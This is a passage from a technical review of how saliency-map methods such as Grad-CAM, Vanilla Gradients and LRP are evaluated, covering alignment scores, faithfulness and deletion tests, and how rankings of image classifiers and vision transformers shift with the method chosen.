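For nine of the eleven saliency methods, whichever of VGG-16 and ResNet-50 scores higher on the Pointing Game also scores higher on the mass share and the highest 1,000 pixels. The exceptions are DeepLIFT and KernelSHAP, for which the networks are nearly tied on at least two of the three scores. This fits Bang and colleagues' finding that different alignment scores give similar rankings. In this comparison, the ranking depends more on the saliency method than on the score.

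The transformer's rank varies even more. ViT-B/16 scores 0.361 under Vanilla Gradients, about half of VGG-16's 0.738, but 0.873 under LRP-γ, where VGG-16 scores 0.692. The confidence intervals are far apart under both methods, so this is the clearest rank reversal in the table. Swin similarly moved from last place to first in Morrison and colleagues' experiment.

Tuning accounts for part of the size of this reversal. The researchers chose LRP-γ's settings separately for each network on 50 other photographs, and its rules for the transformer differ in detail from those for convolutional networks. The table uses the settings that gave the best localization on those photographs. With the settings chosen for faithfulness instead, the transformer still leads VGG-16, but by 0.844 to 0.793, and the intervals overlap slightly.

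The transformer's low scores under pixel-level gradients probably come from its architecture. Bang and colleagues observed that Vanilla Gradients often highlights rectangular areas of the image when applied to transformers, because they process images in patches. XRAI also starts from pixel gradients, so the same problem may have lowered the scores of Swin and CaiT in Morrison and colleagues' experiment, although they did not test this.

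KernelSHAP has the opposite effect and makes the networks look almost identical, with scores between 0.954 and 0.965. Its large patches of equal values make hits easy, and the score can't separate the networks when nearly every map gets a hit. A small difference between models may therefore mean that they are equally well aligned, or that the saliency method and score together made hits too easy.

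The method can also change conclusions about a single network on different data. *Playing the Network Backward* tested ViT-B/16 again on PASCAL VOC 2012, using 2,743 combinations of a photograph and an object class in it. The researchers asked for the logit of the ImageNet class that best matched the object, such as "sorrel" for a horse. The Pointing Game scores were:

| | ImageNet-S | PASCAL VOC |
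|---|---|---|
| Vanilla Gradients | 0.361 | 0.360 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.706 | 0.557 |
| LRP-γ | 0.873 | 0.591 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.961 | 0.793 |

Under Vanilla Gradients, the network seems to locate objects equally well in both collections, but under LRP-γ its score is 0.282 lower on PASCAL VOC. Some decline is likely because objects in PASCAL VOC tend to be smaller and photographs often contain several kinds of object. The mass share under Vanilla Gradients fell from 0.411 to 0.295, so the unchanged score under that method probably doesn't show robustness. The researchers also retuned SmoothGrad and LRP-γ for the new photographs, which changed their settings slightly.

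### Seven methods against radiologists

Most of these experiments use photographs of animals and everyday objects, where people easily agree on what the object is and roughly where it ends. Medical annotations are less certain, and a low score could lead a hospital to reject a useful classifier. A test on chest X-rays addressed this by scoring human experts the same way as the saliency maps.

Two radiologists outlined ten types of finding, such as an enlarged heart, a collapsed lung or an implanted device, on X-rays from 500 patients. Three other radiologists independently outlined the same findings, and their agreement with the first two served as the human benchmark. The researchers compared the first two radiologists' outlines with maps from seven saliency methods: Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation, Eigen-CAM (which looks for the main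 pattern in the feature maps) and occlusion (which covers parts of the image).

They first tested three of the methods with three network architectures. Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121 generally did best, so they used this combination for the detailed comparison with the radiologists. All seven methods performed worse than the human benchmark overall.

Averaged over the ten findings, Grad-CAM's IoU was 24.0% lower than the radiologists' (95% confidence interval 18.2 to 29.6%), and its hit rate, the Pointing Game score, was 29.4% lower (23.1 to 35.5%). The gap was widest for lung lesions, where Grad-CAM's IoU was 76.2% lower.

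The network detected implanted devices very well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.969, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. But its Grad-CAM maps for these devices scored poorly, with an IoU of 0.163 and a hit rate of 0.355.

The choice of score changed the conclusion for some findings. Grad-CAM had a significantly higher IoU than the radiologists for two of the ten findings, but it did not have a significantly higher hit rate for any. For one of the two, consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), its IoU was 128.1% higher. Consolidation often has no sharp border, and radiologists use some discretion in drawing one, so two experts can point to the same problem and still draw outlines with little overlap.

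The highest human IoU was only 0.720, for an enlarged heart. For all the scores in this section, then, an IoU well below 1 may be close to the best that an independent expert could achieve. The gap between that level and 1 varies with the kind of object.

Grad-CAM also scored worse on small, elongated or irregular findings, and its salient regions were often much larger than the experts' outlines. The researchers suspect this is partly because its map has only 14 by 14 cells to cover an X-ray of about 2,000 by 2,000 pixels. A classifier for small lesions could therefore score below one for enlarged hearts even if both relied on exactly the right tissue.

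The researchers first set the threshold automatically, then repeated the analysis with thresholds tuned on separate images for the highest IoU. This did not significantly change the comparison with the radiologists.

The main results came from maps averaged over several trained versions of the network. Maps from the single best version had a lower IoU for all ten findings and a lower hit rate for six. Averaging may remove errors peculiar to one version, but it also means that the higher scores describe the group of networks rather than any one of them.

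The researchers were careful in interpreting the gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists, because a low score can have several causes. The network may rely on the wrong tissue, the saliency method may misrepresent a network that relies on the right tissue, or both may be at fault. The second possibility worried them most, since it could lead people to reject a good model. Comparisons between two models have the same problem when the ranking reverses between methods, because at least one ranking must be wrong about which model relies more on the annotated region.

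### Agreement about parts of an object

Changing the method does not always change the conclusion. In *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, Hinns and Martens (2025) asked the coarser question of which parts of an object matter most to a classifier across many images, and the results from six saliency methods largely agreed.

Their test used a VGG16 network and 100 photographs of Chihuahuas. A segmentation program looked for twelve parts in each photograph, including the eyes, ears, head and body. Hinns and Martens then computed the average saliency in each part:

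average saliency of a part = (sum of map values in the part) / (number of pixels in the part)

Dividing by the number of pixels keeps a large part, such as the body, from ranking highest just because it covers more of the image. If the map contains negative values, the researchers take the absolute value only after averaging, so positive and negative values within a part can cancel. They then rank the parts within each photograph and average the ranks over all photographs.

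These steps remove several of the differences between methods. Averaging over a part smooths out fine texture, much as blurring does. Ranking the parts makes the map's scale irrelevant, so the map needs no threshold or rescaling. In the main version of the test, which used a method called Deep Taylor decomposition, the most important parts all belonged to the face, and the eyes ranked first.

Hinns and Martens warn that the agreement between the six methods "can be misleading". The segmentation program does not find every part in every photograph, and a missing part is ranked just below the parts that were found, whichever saliency method is used.

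For example, suppose that the program finds the tail in only 20 of the 100 photographs and finds nine other parts in each of the remaining 80. In those 80, the tail is ranked tenth. If one saliency method gives the tail an average rank of 2 where it is visible and another gives it a rank of 8, the overall averages are

0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.4

0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 10 = 9.6

The two methods' ranks for the tail differ by six places when it is visible, but by only 1.2 places in the final ranking. Both methods would rank the tail near the bottom, mainly because it is so often out of view. To make this easier to spot, Hinns and Martens also report each part's average rank in the photographs where it was found, and the number of those photographs.

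Some of the agreement is probably genuine, because parts of the face are visible in most pictures of Chihuahuas. Methods that give different scores to individual pixels could plausibly still rank the face above the legs. But the test covered only one class and one network, and it compared parts of an object within that network. Two saliency methods could both indicate that VGG-16 and ResNet-50 rely mostly on a dog's face, yet differ on which network relies on it more.

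## Which map is right about what the model relies on?

Alignment scores measure how closely a saliency map agrees with people, and a map can agree with people while being wrong about the model. So when Vanilla Gradients and Grad-CAM rank two networks in opposite orders, Grad-CAM's usually higher scores are not enough reason to trust it over Vanilla Gradients.

### Why a higher alignment score doesn't make a map more faithful

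Suppose a classifier recognizes dogs mainly by the lawn. In one image, the dog logit is 10, with the lawn contributing 9 and the dog contributing 1. A map that shows these contributions correctly puts only 10% of its mass inside the dog's outline. A second method puts 70% there and gets a higher alignment score, even though its map is wrong about this model. Anyone who believes the second map may approve a classifier that fails on photos of dogs at the beach.

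In the extreme case, a program could ignore the classifier and return the annotation as its map. It would score 1 for every model.

In *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) distinguish a map's plausibility (how well it fits human thinking) from its faithfulness. Sarpong and Commey criticize the Pointing Game and IoU for mixing the two.

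Liu and colleagues also showed that plausibility and faithfulness can move in opposite directions. They trained a new way of combining Grad-CAM's feature maps and gradients so that the resulting maps would resemble where people had looked. They tested it on two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and Xception, with photographs from 18 ImageNet classes. They measured faithfulness by deleting or inserting the highlighted areas, much as Muzellec and colleagues did. The new maps were more plausible, because they better matched where people had looked, but they were less faithful to the networks.

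For object detectors, which have to find every car or pedestrian in a street scene, the training improved both plausibility and faithfulness. Maps of human attention were generally more faithful to the detectors than maps from existing gradient-based methods. This makes sense if the detectors use the cars themselves to find cars, because where people looked for cars would then be a good guess at what matters to the detector. Plausible maps can therefore be faithful when a model works as people expect, but an alignment score is supposed to help determine whether it does.

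### Two views of disagreement

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) treat disagreement between methods as a practical failure in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Twenty-two of them almost always used several explanation methods for the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

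Nearly all of them (24) thought that the values from different methods were not directly comparable. They were bothered when methods disagreed about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each one counted for or against the prediction. One of them had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into measures. The simplest is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common:

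feature agreement = (number of features in both top-k sets) / k

For the eight-pixel toy network, Grad-CAM's top two pixels are 1 and 2, while Vanilla Gradients has a three-way tie between pixels 1, 3 and 7. With k = 2, the agreement is 0.5 or 0, depending on how the program breaks the tie. The two methods can't show the sign disagreement that 19 of the 25 cared about, because their finished maps contain no negative values.

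In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. The researchers worry that people in this position will act on a misleading explanation and, for example, deploy a racially biased model.

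*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) responds with a training method that lets developers control how much the saliency methods disagree. That could spare users some confusion, but agreement is not evidence that the maps are correct, because two methods can agree on the wrong region. Training for agreement also produces a different model from the one whose maps originally disagreed.

Sarpong and Commey take the opposite view, that methods which compute different quantities should not be expected to agree. Their example is a model with two inputs,

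f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ · x₂

at the point (1, 1). From the baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each input a credit of 1/2. From the baseline (1, 0), it gives x₁ nothing and x₂ everything, because only x₂ changes along the way. Neither answer is a mistake. They explain different comparisons, even though the model, the input and the formula are the same.

They conclude that the question of which of two methods is correct is usually "ill-posed". In their view, a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share basic choices, such as the baseline and the way of removing a feature. Otherwise it reflects differences in those choices.

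How far each view holds depends on which of the three meanings of "relies on" is intended. If it means sensitivity to tiny changes, Vanilla Gradients is right by definition, so no experiment could favour Grad-CAM. If it means contribution, Grad-CAM's cell totals are exact in networks that end in global average pooling and one linear layer, but the HiResCAM critique showed that they are not exact in general. Sarpong and Commey's view explains the disagreement well for these two meanings.

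Removal effects are harder, because neither method is defined by them. Sarpong and Commey themselves give an example of how badly a gradient can mislead here:

f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), at x = 1

The slope at this point is only 0.034, so a gradient map would show the feature as almost irrelevant. Yet setting x to 0 lowers the output by 0.993, nearly its full value. The gradient correctly measures the effect of a small change in x, but it misleads someone who wants to know what happens without the feature.

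Krishna and colleagues have a point here, because people who use these maps usually have one question and one decision to make. Once the question is fixed, a map can be wrong. Some maps are wrong whatever the question. When Grad-CAM highlighted a second dog in a part of the image that was disconnected from the classifier, its map was wrong as a measure of sensitivity, of contribution and of the effect of removal.

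Sarpong and Commey's principle also seems slightly too strong. In the example above, a small slope together with a large removal effect shows that the model's output has levelled off. We can therefore learn about the model from a disagreement between two methods with different definitions, if we know what each one measures.

### Tests with a planted cue

One way to find out whether a map is right is to build a model whose shortcut is known in advance. Bang and colleagues did this in their tests with digits and smiles, where the shortcuts were a coloured square and hair colour. The fuller results are:

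| | Sound model | Model with shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| **Digits** | | |
| Accuracy when the colour matches the digit | 98.1% | 99.6% |
| Accuracy when the colour is random | 98.1% | 46.1% |
| Pointing Game on the digit, Vanilla Gradients | 0.699 | 0.048 |
| Pointing Game on the square, Vanilla Gradients | 0.000 | 0.937 |
| **Smiles** | | |
| Accuracy when hair colour predicts smiling | 91.8% | 93.6% |
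| Accuracy when it doesn't | 92.4% | 66.2% |
| Pointing Game on the mouth, Grad-CAM | 0.263 | 0.000 |

In the smile task too, the accuracies confirm the shortcut without a saliency map. In the training photographs, smiling people with black hair and unsmiling people with blond hair outnumbered the other two groups by 100 to 1. The model was 99.7% and 99.8% accurate on the two common groups but only 15.0% and 47.0% accurate on the two rare ones, which is worse than guessing.

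The digit test is the more convincing of the two because it scored the cue as well as the object. IoU fell from 0.294 to 0.087 on the digit and rose from 0.001 to 0.222 on the square, and the Pointing Game scores moved in the same directions.

The smile test scored only the mouth. A score of zero means the map peaked somewhere else, possibly on the hair, the nose or the wall behind the person. Bang and colleagues' example images show highlights on hair and eyebrows, but a few examples can't replace a score for those regions.

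In their own later experiment, the smile classifier that mostly looked at the nose also almost never had its Grad-CAM peak on the mouth, although its balanced training data contained no hair shortcut. The two experiments marked the mouth differently, so their scores are not strictly comparable, but a near-zero mouth score isn't enough to diagnose a hair-colour bias.

Neither test shows whether Vanilla Gradients or Grad-CAM is better at finding shortcuts, because each used only one method. In the test with the small square, Grad-CAM might have highlighted a much larger area than the square itself. In the smile test, Vanilla Gradients might have scattered its highest points over the face and hair, making the maps for the two models look alike. A fair test would apply both methods to the same models and score the maps on both the cue and the object.

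Sarpong and Commey describe a similar protocol that Bastings and colleagues created for text classifiers. Bastings and colleagues plant certain words as shortcuts, verify that the trained model uses them, and check whether each saliency method ranks those words near the top. Human annotations can't provide such a standard because they record the words people would use, which may differ from the ones the model uses.

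### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In the digit test, the low alignment score on the digit would have alerted a developer who knew nothing about the square, but someone still had to look at the maps or score that corner to identify the square as the cause. This partly supports the advantage Bang and colleagues claim for alignment scores, that they can expose a shortcut nobody has thought of.

Other shortcuts would not lower the score at all. Bang and colleagues give the example of a model that recognizes apples only by their colour, because every apple in its training data was red. Its maps could lie entirely on the apple and score very well, since a map shows where something mattered but not what the model used at that location.

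Some cues have no specific location. If every photograph of a dog came from a slightly blurry camera, the blur would cover the whole image. A map might then highlight the dog's outline, where blur shows most clearly, and a person would conclude that the model was relying on the dog. *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly, Abelson and Kim, 2022) raises this concern more generally. Planted-cue tests can make a method look more useful than it is, because researchers choose a cue that is easy to see and know where to look for it.

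### Randomizing the weights

Another kind of test is much less demanding. If a map explains what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is erased. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed this test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). As Sarpong and Commey describe it, they replaced a trained network's weights with random values, layer by layer or cumulatively, and compared the maps before and after. In a second version, they trained a network on shuffled labels.

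The best-known failure was Guided Backpropagation. Its maps looked much the same when the model's weights were random, so they can't be good evidence of what the weights contain.

*Playing the Network Backward* repeated the test with random weights in every convolutional and linear layer. It compared the maps by the rank order of their pixels and by their edge patterns. A value near 0 means the map changed completely, which is the desired result.

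| | VGG-16, pixel ranks | VGG-16, edges | ResNet-50, pixel ranks | ResNet-50, edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla Gradients | 0.013 | 0.009 | 0.148 | 0.134 |
| Grad-CAM | −0.007 | 0.069 | 0.020 | 0.072 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.207 | 0.348 | 0.277 | 0.424 |
| LRP-ε | 0.341 | 0.457 | 0.250 | 0.393 |

Vanilla Gradients and Grad-CAM both do well on the test, which can rule out some methods but gives no basis for choosing between these two. Sarpong and Commey call the test necessary but not sufficient, and a method that passes can still be uninformative.

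A 2023 paper by Binder, Weber and colleagues also criticizes the test as a way of ranking methods. One weakness is that a program could ignore the network, draw fresh random noise for every map, and still get a perfect score of about 0.

Vanilla Gradients may benefit from this weakness. *Playing the Network Backward* also added slight noise to 200 images, without changing the weights, and measured how much the maps changed relative to their own size. The average change on VGG-16 was 0.947 for Vanilla Gradients and 0.334 for Grad-CAM, and on ResNet-50 it was 1.072 and 0.207. A gradient map that changes this much when the image barely changes would probably change with new weights too, whether or not it shows what the old weights had learned.

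A poor result can also have more than one explanation. After VGG-16 was randomized, the edges in LIME's maps stayed very similar (0.864), but the pixel ranks did not (0.257). LIME's patches follow the edges of the photograph, so their borders do not depend on the network. Whether LIME seems to pass therefore depends on the similarity measure.

The paper also found that, in the vision transformer ViT-B/16, randomizing the network changed the calculation behind one form of relevance propagation, but much of that change wasn't visible in the finished map. The randomized network's maps kept a rank correlation of 0.454 with the trained network's maps. But the paths along which the method passed relevance back through the two networks differed about as much as those of two unrelated random networks. That may interest someone repairing the method, but a user who sees only the map still can't tell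 the trained network from the random one.

### Changing the class

A map should usually also change when it explains a different class. In *CASE*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) kept the network and image fixed and computed maps for the network's two most probable classes. They then measured feature agreement between the two maps on the top 5% of pixels. A method passed if the median agreement was significantly below 50%.

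In tests across four convolutional architectures and two collections of photographs, most of the five CAM-type methods failed. In one example, Grad-CAM's maps for the two classes were almost identical. The *Grad-CAM* paper's photograph of a cat and a dog, in which the two animals were in different places, may therefore give too favorable an impression of the method.

High overlap can be correct, however. A network's two best guesses are often similar, such as two breeds of terrier, and the evidence for both may lie in the same head. If the ears are evidence for one breed and the muzzle for the other, Grad-CAM can't show this when both fall into the same few cells. Williamson and colleagues also report overlap between classes with little in common. That is harder to justify, though a network might use the same region for those classes too.

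A saliency map that highlights the dog's head may correctly show where the evidence for "terrier" is without explaining why the network ranked "terrier" above "poodle". This limits what a reader can conclude from an alignment score.

### Deleting the highlighted pixels

The tests so far check whether a map changes when the model or the class changes. Pixel flipping directly tests how removing the pixels a map marks as important affects the logit. It replaces pixels with a neutral value, starting with the most important, and records the logit after each step. If the map correctly identifies the pixels the network relies on, the logit should fall quickly.

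*Playing the Network Backward* applied this test to its 565 photographs. Each step replaced about 1% of the image's colour values with the image's mean. The score was the average logit over the first 5% or 20% of the steps, so lower was better. A second test added up each map's values over patches of 39 by 39 pixels and deleted whole patches, most important first, until none were left.

| | VGG-16, Vanilla Gradients | VGG-16, Grad-CAM | ResNet-50, Vanilla Gradients | ResNet-50, Grad-CAM |
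|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels, first 5% | 14.47 | 16.36 | 6.33 | 6.42 |
| Pixels, first 20% | 10.96 | 12.47 | 5.91 | 6.15 |
| Patches | 6.47 | 5.64 | 5.03 | 4.34 |

(Only scores for the same network and the same test are comparable, because the networks' logits have different scales.)

Vanilla Gradients does better than Grad-CAM when the test removes single pixels, but worse when it removes patches. On VGG-16, the 95% confidence intervals are well separated in all three rows. On ResNet-50, the difference for patches is just as clear, but the differences for pixels are small and the intervals overlap.

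So even deletion tests don't give a single answer, probably because each kind of deletion destroys different information. The top pixels of a gradient map are scattered, so replacing them leaves specks that disrupt fine texture across the whole image. Grad-CAM's top pixels form a blob, and replacing them leaves the rest of the image intact for the network to use. When patches are deleted instead, both methods have to remove solid squares, and Grad-CAM is better at choosing them.

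A random pixel order would have been a useful control, since random specks also disrupt texture. Without one, we can't tell how much of Vanilla Gradients' lead comes from choosing the right pixels and how much from choosing scattered ones.

The patch test is better suited to checking whether a classifier needs the dog or the lawn, because these are large, connected regions. Grad-CAM does better on that test. It also did better on a ResNet50 in the insertion and deletion test by Muzellec and colleagues, even though that test followed the maps' own order of importance.

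LRP-γ, a form of relevance propagation, predicted removal effects better than either method in every row of the table when the researchers chose its settings for faithfulness. It scored 12.66, 7.89 and 5.08 on VGG-16 and 5.65, 4.43 and 3.93 on ResNet-50. With the same settings, it scored lower than Grad-CAM in the Pointing Game on both VGG-16 (0.793 to 0.830) and ResNet-50 (0.834 to 0.873), so someone choosing between the two by Pointing Game score would have picked the worse predictor of removal effects.

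The paper's own method allows a closer comparison because it has a "temperature" that controls how narrowly the map concentrates on the strongest paths through the network. For one configuration on ViT-B/16, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 0.7 lowered the share of the map's mass inside the object from 0.705 to 0.549. It also improved the pixel-flipping score over the first 20%, where lower is better, from 7.60 to 6.78. The broader map matched the annotation less well but better predicted the network's response to pixel flipping. Raising the temperature further, to 1, made both scores worse, so a map that matches the annotation less well is not necessarily more faithful.

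### Are images with holes a fair test?

A deletion test can leave a photograph with a few thousand grey specks, unlike the images the classifier was trained on. If the logit falls, the specks may have removed evidence the classifier relied on, or the classifier may be responding to the unfamiliar specks themselves. Sarpong and Commey credit Hooker and colleagues with this objection, and *Playing the Network Backward* gives it as one reason for emphasizing alignment scores over deletion tests.

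Two small models show how serious the problem can be. Suppose that two features always have the same value in real images, and compare

f = x₁

g = x₁ + 10 · (x₁ − x₂)

On every real image, x₁ equals x₂, so f and g give identical outputs. At (1, 1), both return 1. Setting x₂ to zero leaves f at 1 but raises g to 11. Setting x₁ to zero lowers f to 0 and g to −10. The removal effects differ because deletion tests the models on images that don't occur.

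Hooker and colleagues' remedy is "remove and retrain", or ROAR. They delete the pixels that a method ranks highest from the training images, train a new network on the altered images, and compare its accuracy with that of a network trained on images with randomly deleted pixels. Because the new network was trained on images with missing pixels, a larger loss of accuracy should mean that the deleted pixels carried more information. Sarpong and Commey consider this one of the more defensible tests, but it takes a lot of computation because every method and every amount of deletion needs its own training run.

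Retraining also means that ROAR measures which pixels hold information that can't be found elsewhere, and this may differ from what a particular model relies on. For example, a classifier might use only the dog's face. If the faces are deleted, a new network could learn to use tails and do just as well. The face would then seem hardly to matter under ROAR, which is true of the task but false of the original classifier.

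These tests are imperfect, and they may not agree with each other. Sarpong and Commey report that Tomsett and colleagues found only weak correlations between several popular measures of faithfulness, and that the method ranked first by one measure often came last by another. The reversal between pixels and patches is a mild example of this disagreement.

A better kind of removal replaces the cue with something equally ordinary. When Bang and colleagues gave the digits squares of random colours, the model had already seen every colour and every digit, and only the combinations were new. Strange-looking images are therefore much less likely to explain the shortcut model's drop in accuracy than a drop caused by grey specks. The equivalent for the dog on the lawn is a photograph of a dog on a beach.

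## Is keeping to one method enough for a fair comparison?

Suppose a developer scores model A with Grad-CAM and gets an IoU of 0.40, while a colleague scores model B with Vanilla Gradients and gets 0.15. They can't conclude from these scores which model is better aligned, because Grad-CAM tends to produce higher scores than Vanilla Gradients whatever the model. Bang and colleagues therefore want every comparison to use a single saliency method, so that a difference between methods isn't mistaken for a difference in how the models behave.

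The rule is sound, but a single method can still favour one of the two models.

### What the rule removes and what it leaves

A score can be written as a sum of four parts:

score = overall average + model effect + method effect + interaction

The model effect is how far a model's scores lie above or below the average across all methods. The method effect is how far a saliency method's scores lie above or below the average across all models. The interaction is the remaining amount that a particular model gains or loses under a particular method.

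If both models get their scores from Grad-CAM, the overall average and the method effect cancel:

gap under Grad-CAM = difference in model effects + difference in interactions

These invented scores show why the interaction matters:

| | Vanilla Gradients | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Without interaction, model A | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Without interaction, model B | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| With interaction, model A | 0.10 | 0.50 |
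| With interaction, model B | 0.15 | 0.45 |

Without an interaction, Grad-CAM adds 0.30 to both scores, so B correctly leads by 0.05 under either method. Keeping to one method is then enough for a fair comparison, whereas scoring A with Grad-CAM and B with the other method would put A ahead by 0.25.

With an interaction, Grad-CAM adds 0.40 to A's score but only 0.30 to B's. B leads by 0.05 under Vanilla Gradients, and A leads by 0.05 under Grad-CAM. Each comparison keeps to one method, yet they contradict each other. Both models average 0.30 across the two methods, so the gap under each method comes entirely from the interaction.

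With two methods, half the sum of the two gaps is the difference in model effects, and half their difference is the part due to interaction. The ranking reverses whenever the interaction part is larger in absolute value than the difference in model effects. The reversal between VGG-16 and ResNet-50 shows that interactions this large occur in practice.

An interaction doesn't always reverse the ranking. If Grad-CAM tripled both scores, from 0.10 to 0.30 and from 0.15 to 0.45, B's lead would grow from 0.05 to 0.15. The model effect is an average over the methods that someone happened to include, not a model's "true" alignment, and adding a third method could change it.

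### Patch patterns in transformers

Method and model interact partly because the same formula behaves differently on different architectures. A vision transformer such as ViT-B/16 splits an image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Because these patches show up in Vanilla Gradients maps, Bang and colleagues conclude that the scores of transformers and convolutional networks are "not directly comparable", even though they used the same method for both.

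They also advise choosing a method that suits the model, such as one designed for transformers. That makes sense for studying a single model, but when the comparison includes a ResNet, it conflicts with their rule of keeping to one method. If each network gets the method that suits it best, differences between the methods again affect the comparison.

Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, offer a mathematical account of why transformer gradients are hard to read. They treat each layer as multiplying its input by weights that themselves depend on the input. For a single number, this is

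f(x) = w(x) · x

and the derivative is

f′(x) = w(x) + w′(x) · x

In the derivative w(x) + w′(x) · x, the first term is the weight that the layer actually applies. The second measures how that weight would change if the input changed, and it can be much larger than the first. For example, if w(x) = 2 + 0.01·sin(500x), then near x = 1 the weight stays between 1.99 and 2.01, so the function is practically 2x. But w′(x) · x swings between about −5 and 5, so the derivative ranges from about −3 to 7.

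DAVE drops the unstable term, but a grid pattern remains because it comes from the patches and from how attention routes information between them. To suppress it, Wróbel and colleagues make 50 slightly transformed and noisy copies of the image, compute a map for each, undo the transformations and average the results. Evidence on a dog's ear moves with the ear, so it survives the averaging, while a grid that stays in place is blurred. *Playing the Network Backward* reports that the same kind of averaging removes the grid pattern from its own maps.

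One of their experiments suggests how much such artifacts can distort a comparison. It compared two B-cos transformers, whose own calculations can serve as explanations. One cut the image into patches in the usual way, and the other began with convolutional layers. With the built-in explanations, 69.4% of the map's mass lay inside the object's bounding box for the ordinary version and 75.6% for the convolutional one. With DAVE, the figures were 78.6% and 79.6%. The gap shrank from 6.2 percentage points to about 1, so most of it seems to have come from the maps rather than the models.

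Comparing only transformers with each other doesn't solve the problem. Wróbel and colleagues also tested four transformers of the same size and patch size that differ mainly in their training. These are their scores, in per cent, on a test of whether the map peaks in the right region. (LeGrad is a transformer method based on gradients with respect to the attention maps.)

| | Input-times-gradient | LeGrad | DAVE |
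|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 32.7 | 47.7 | 60.2 |
| DeiT-B | 30.3 | 42.6 | 63.5 |
| DeiT-III-B | 30.0 | 34.6 | 65.8 |
| DINO-B | 33.3 | 29.0 | 51.3 |

The models rank in opposite orders under DAVE and input-times-gradient. The input-times-gradient scores are so close that their order may mean little. But ViT-B scores 13.1 points higher than DeiT-III-B under LeGrad and 5.6 points lower under DAVE, and both methods are meant for transformers.

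### Which layer should Grad-CAM use?

Grad-CAM avoids pixel gradients, but a transformer has no exact equivalent of the last convolutional layer, where researchers normally apply the method.

*Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists six places in each transformer block that could supply the "feature maps", and two ways of computing the weights. ViT-B/16 has 12 blocks, so there are 12 × 6 × 2 = 144 possible maps, not counting maps of the raw attention. For one photograph of a terrier, some of these maps concentrated on the dog, some highlighted its surroundings, and some looked almost inverted.

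Applying Grad-CAM to the last layer, as is usual for convolutional networks, can fail badly in a vision transformer. In a standard vision transformer, the classifier uses only one token, the class token, and the patch tokens can pass information to it only through attention. After the attention step in the last block, changing a patch token can no longer affect the logit, so the logit's derivative with respect to that token is zero. Grad-CAM maps that average the patch derivatives at this point are therefore blank or nearly so. Wall and colleagues found that middle layers often gave more plausible maps, but choosing the layer with the most plausible map would tune the map to human expectations before measuring how well it matches them.

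The choice can affect published comparisons. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, scored nine convolutional networks and two transformers with five methods. For Grad-CAM on the transformers, they used a normalization step that follows the attention in the last block. Their score keeps as many of the map's highest pixels as the annotation contains and measures the share that lies inside it. These are two of the results for photographs of cats and dogs:

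| | Vanilla Gradients | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.337 | 0.368 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.343 | 0.313 |

The two networks score almost the same under Vanilla Gradients, and ResNet-18 scores higher under Grad-CAM. But the animals fill 29.7% of the average image, so a random map would score about 0.30, and the transformer's Grad-CAM score is barely above that.

This may reflect the choice of layer more than the transformer itself. If the classifier reads only the class token, the logit's derivatives with respect to the patches are zero at that layer, so any map must take its weights from the class token. The widely used pytorch-grad-cam library uses a normalization step before the attention, where the patches can still affect the logit. The comparison might have turned out differently there.

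Readers often can't tell which version a paper used. Wall and colleagues examined 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a close relative to transformers. Only 26 justified their adaptation or explicitly relied on an earlier one, while 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks. Most used the maps as illustrations, but 17 used them for quantitative analysis, and those results are impossible to interpret if the paper doesn't report the layer.

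Other methods require similar decisions. With the relevance propagation method in *Playing the Network Backward*, researchers can hold the attention pattern fixed or let gradients flow through it. On ViT-B/16, this choice alone changed the share of the saliency map's mass inside the object from 0.711 to 0.624. Two researchers who report using the same method may therefore have measured different things.

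### The case for several methods

If a result can depend on the method, an obvious remedy is to use more than one. In their position paper *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) argue for this in claims about stability, meaning how little a network's maps change as training continues. They hold that researchers must either test such a claim under several methods or name the one method it applies to, just as they must name the test behind a claim of statistical significance.

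Elangovan and Ting took three convolutional networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained them to sort chest X-rays into five classes. They trained only the final layer for the first ten epochs (passes through the training data), and all layers after that. They then compared each network's maps from epoch 8 with its maps from epoch 19, without human annotation, using IoU to measure the overlap between the two salient regions. They kept only the 2,430 of 3,354 test images that all three networks classified correctly at both points, so a corrected mistake can't explain a change in the maps.

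At the end of training, all three networks had an area under the ROC curve above 0.99. Their stability scores were:

| | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 and DenseNet201 change places between LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, but ResNet50V2 is last under both, so Elangovan and Ting overstate the change when they call it a complete reversal. For InceptionV3 and DenseNet201, the difference in model effects is 0.016 and the interaction part is 0.063, four times as large. InceptionV3's lead over ResNet50V2 is 0.258 under LayerCAM and 0.260 under Grad-CAM++, so there is almost no interaction for that pair. Someone who accepted only the conclusions shared by both methods would rank ResNet50V2 last on this score and leave the other two unranked relative to each other.

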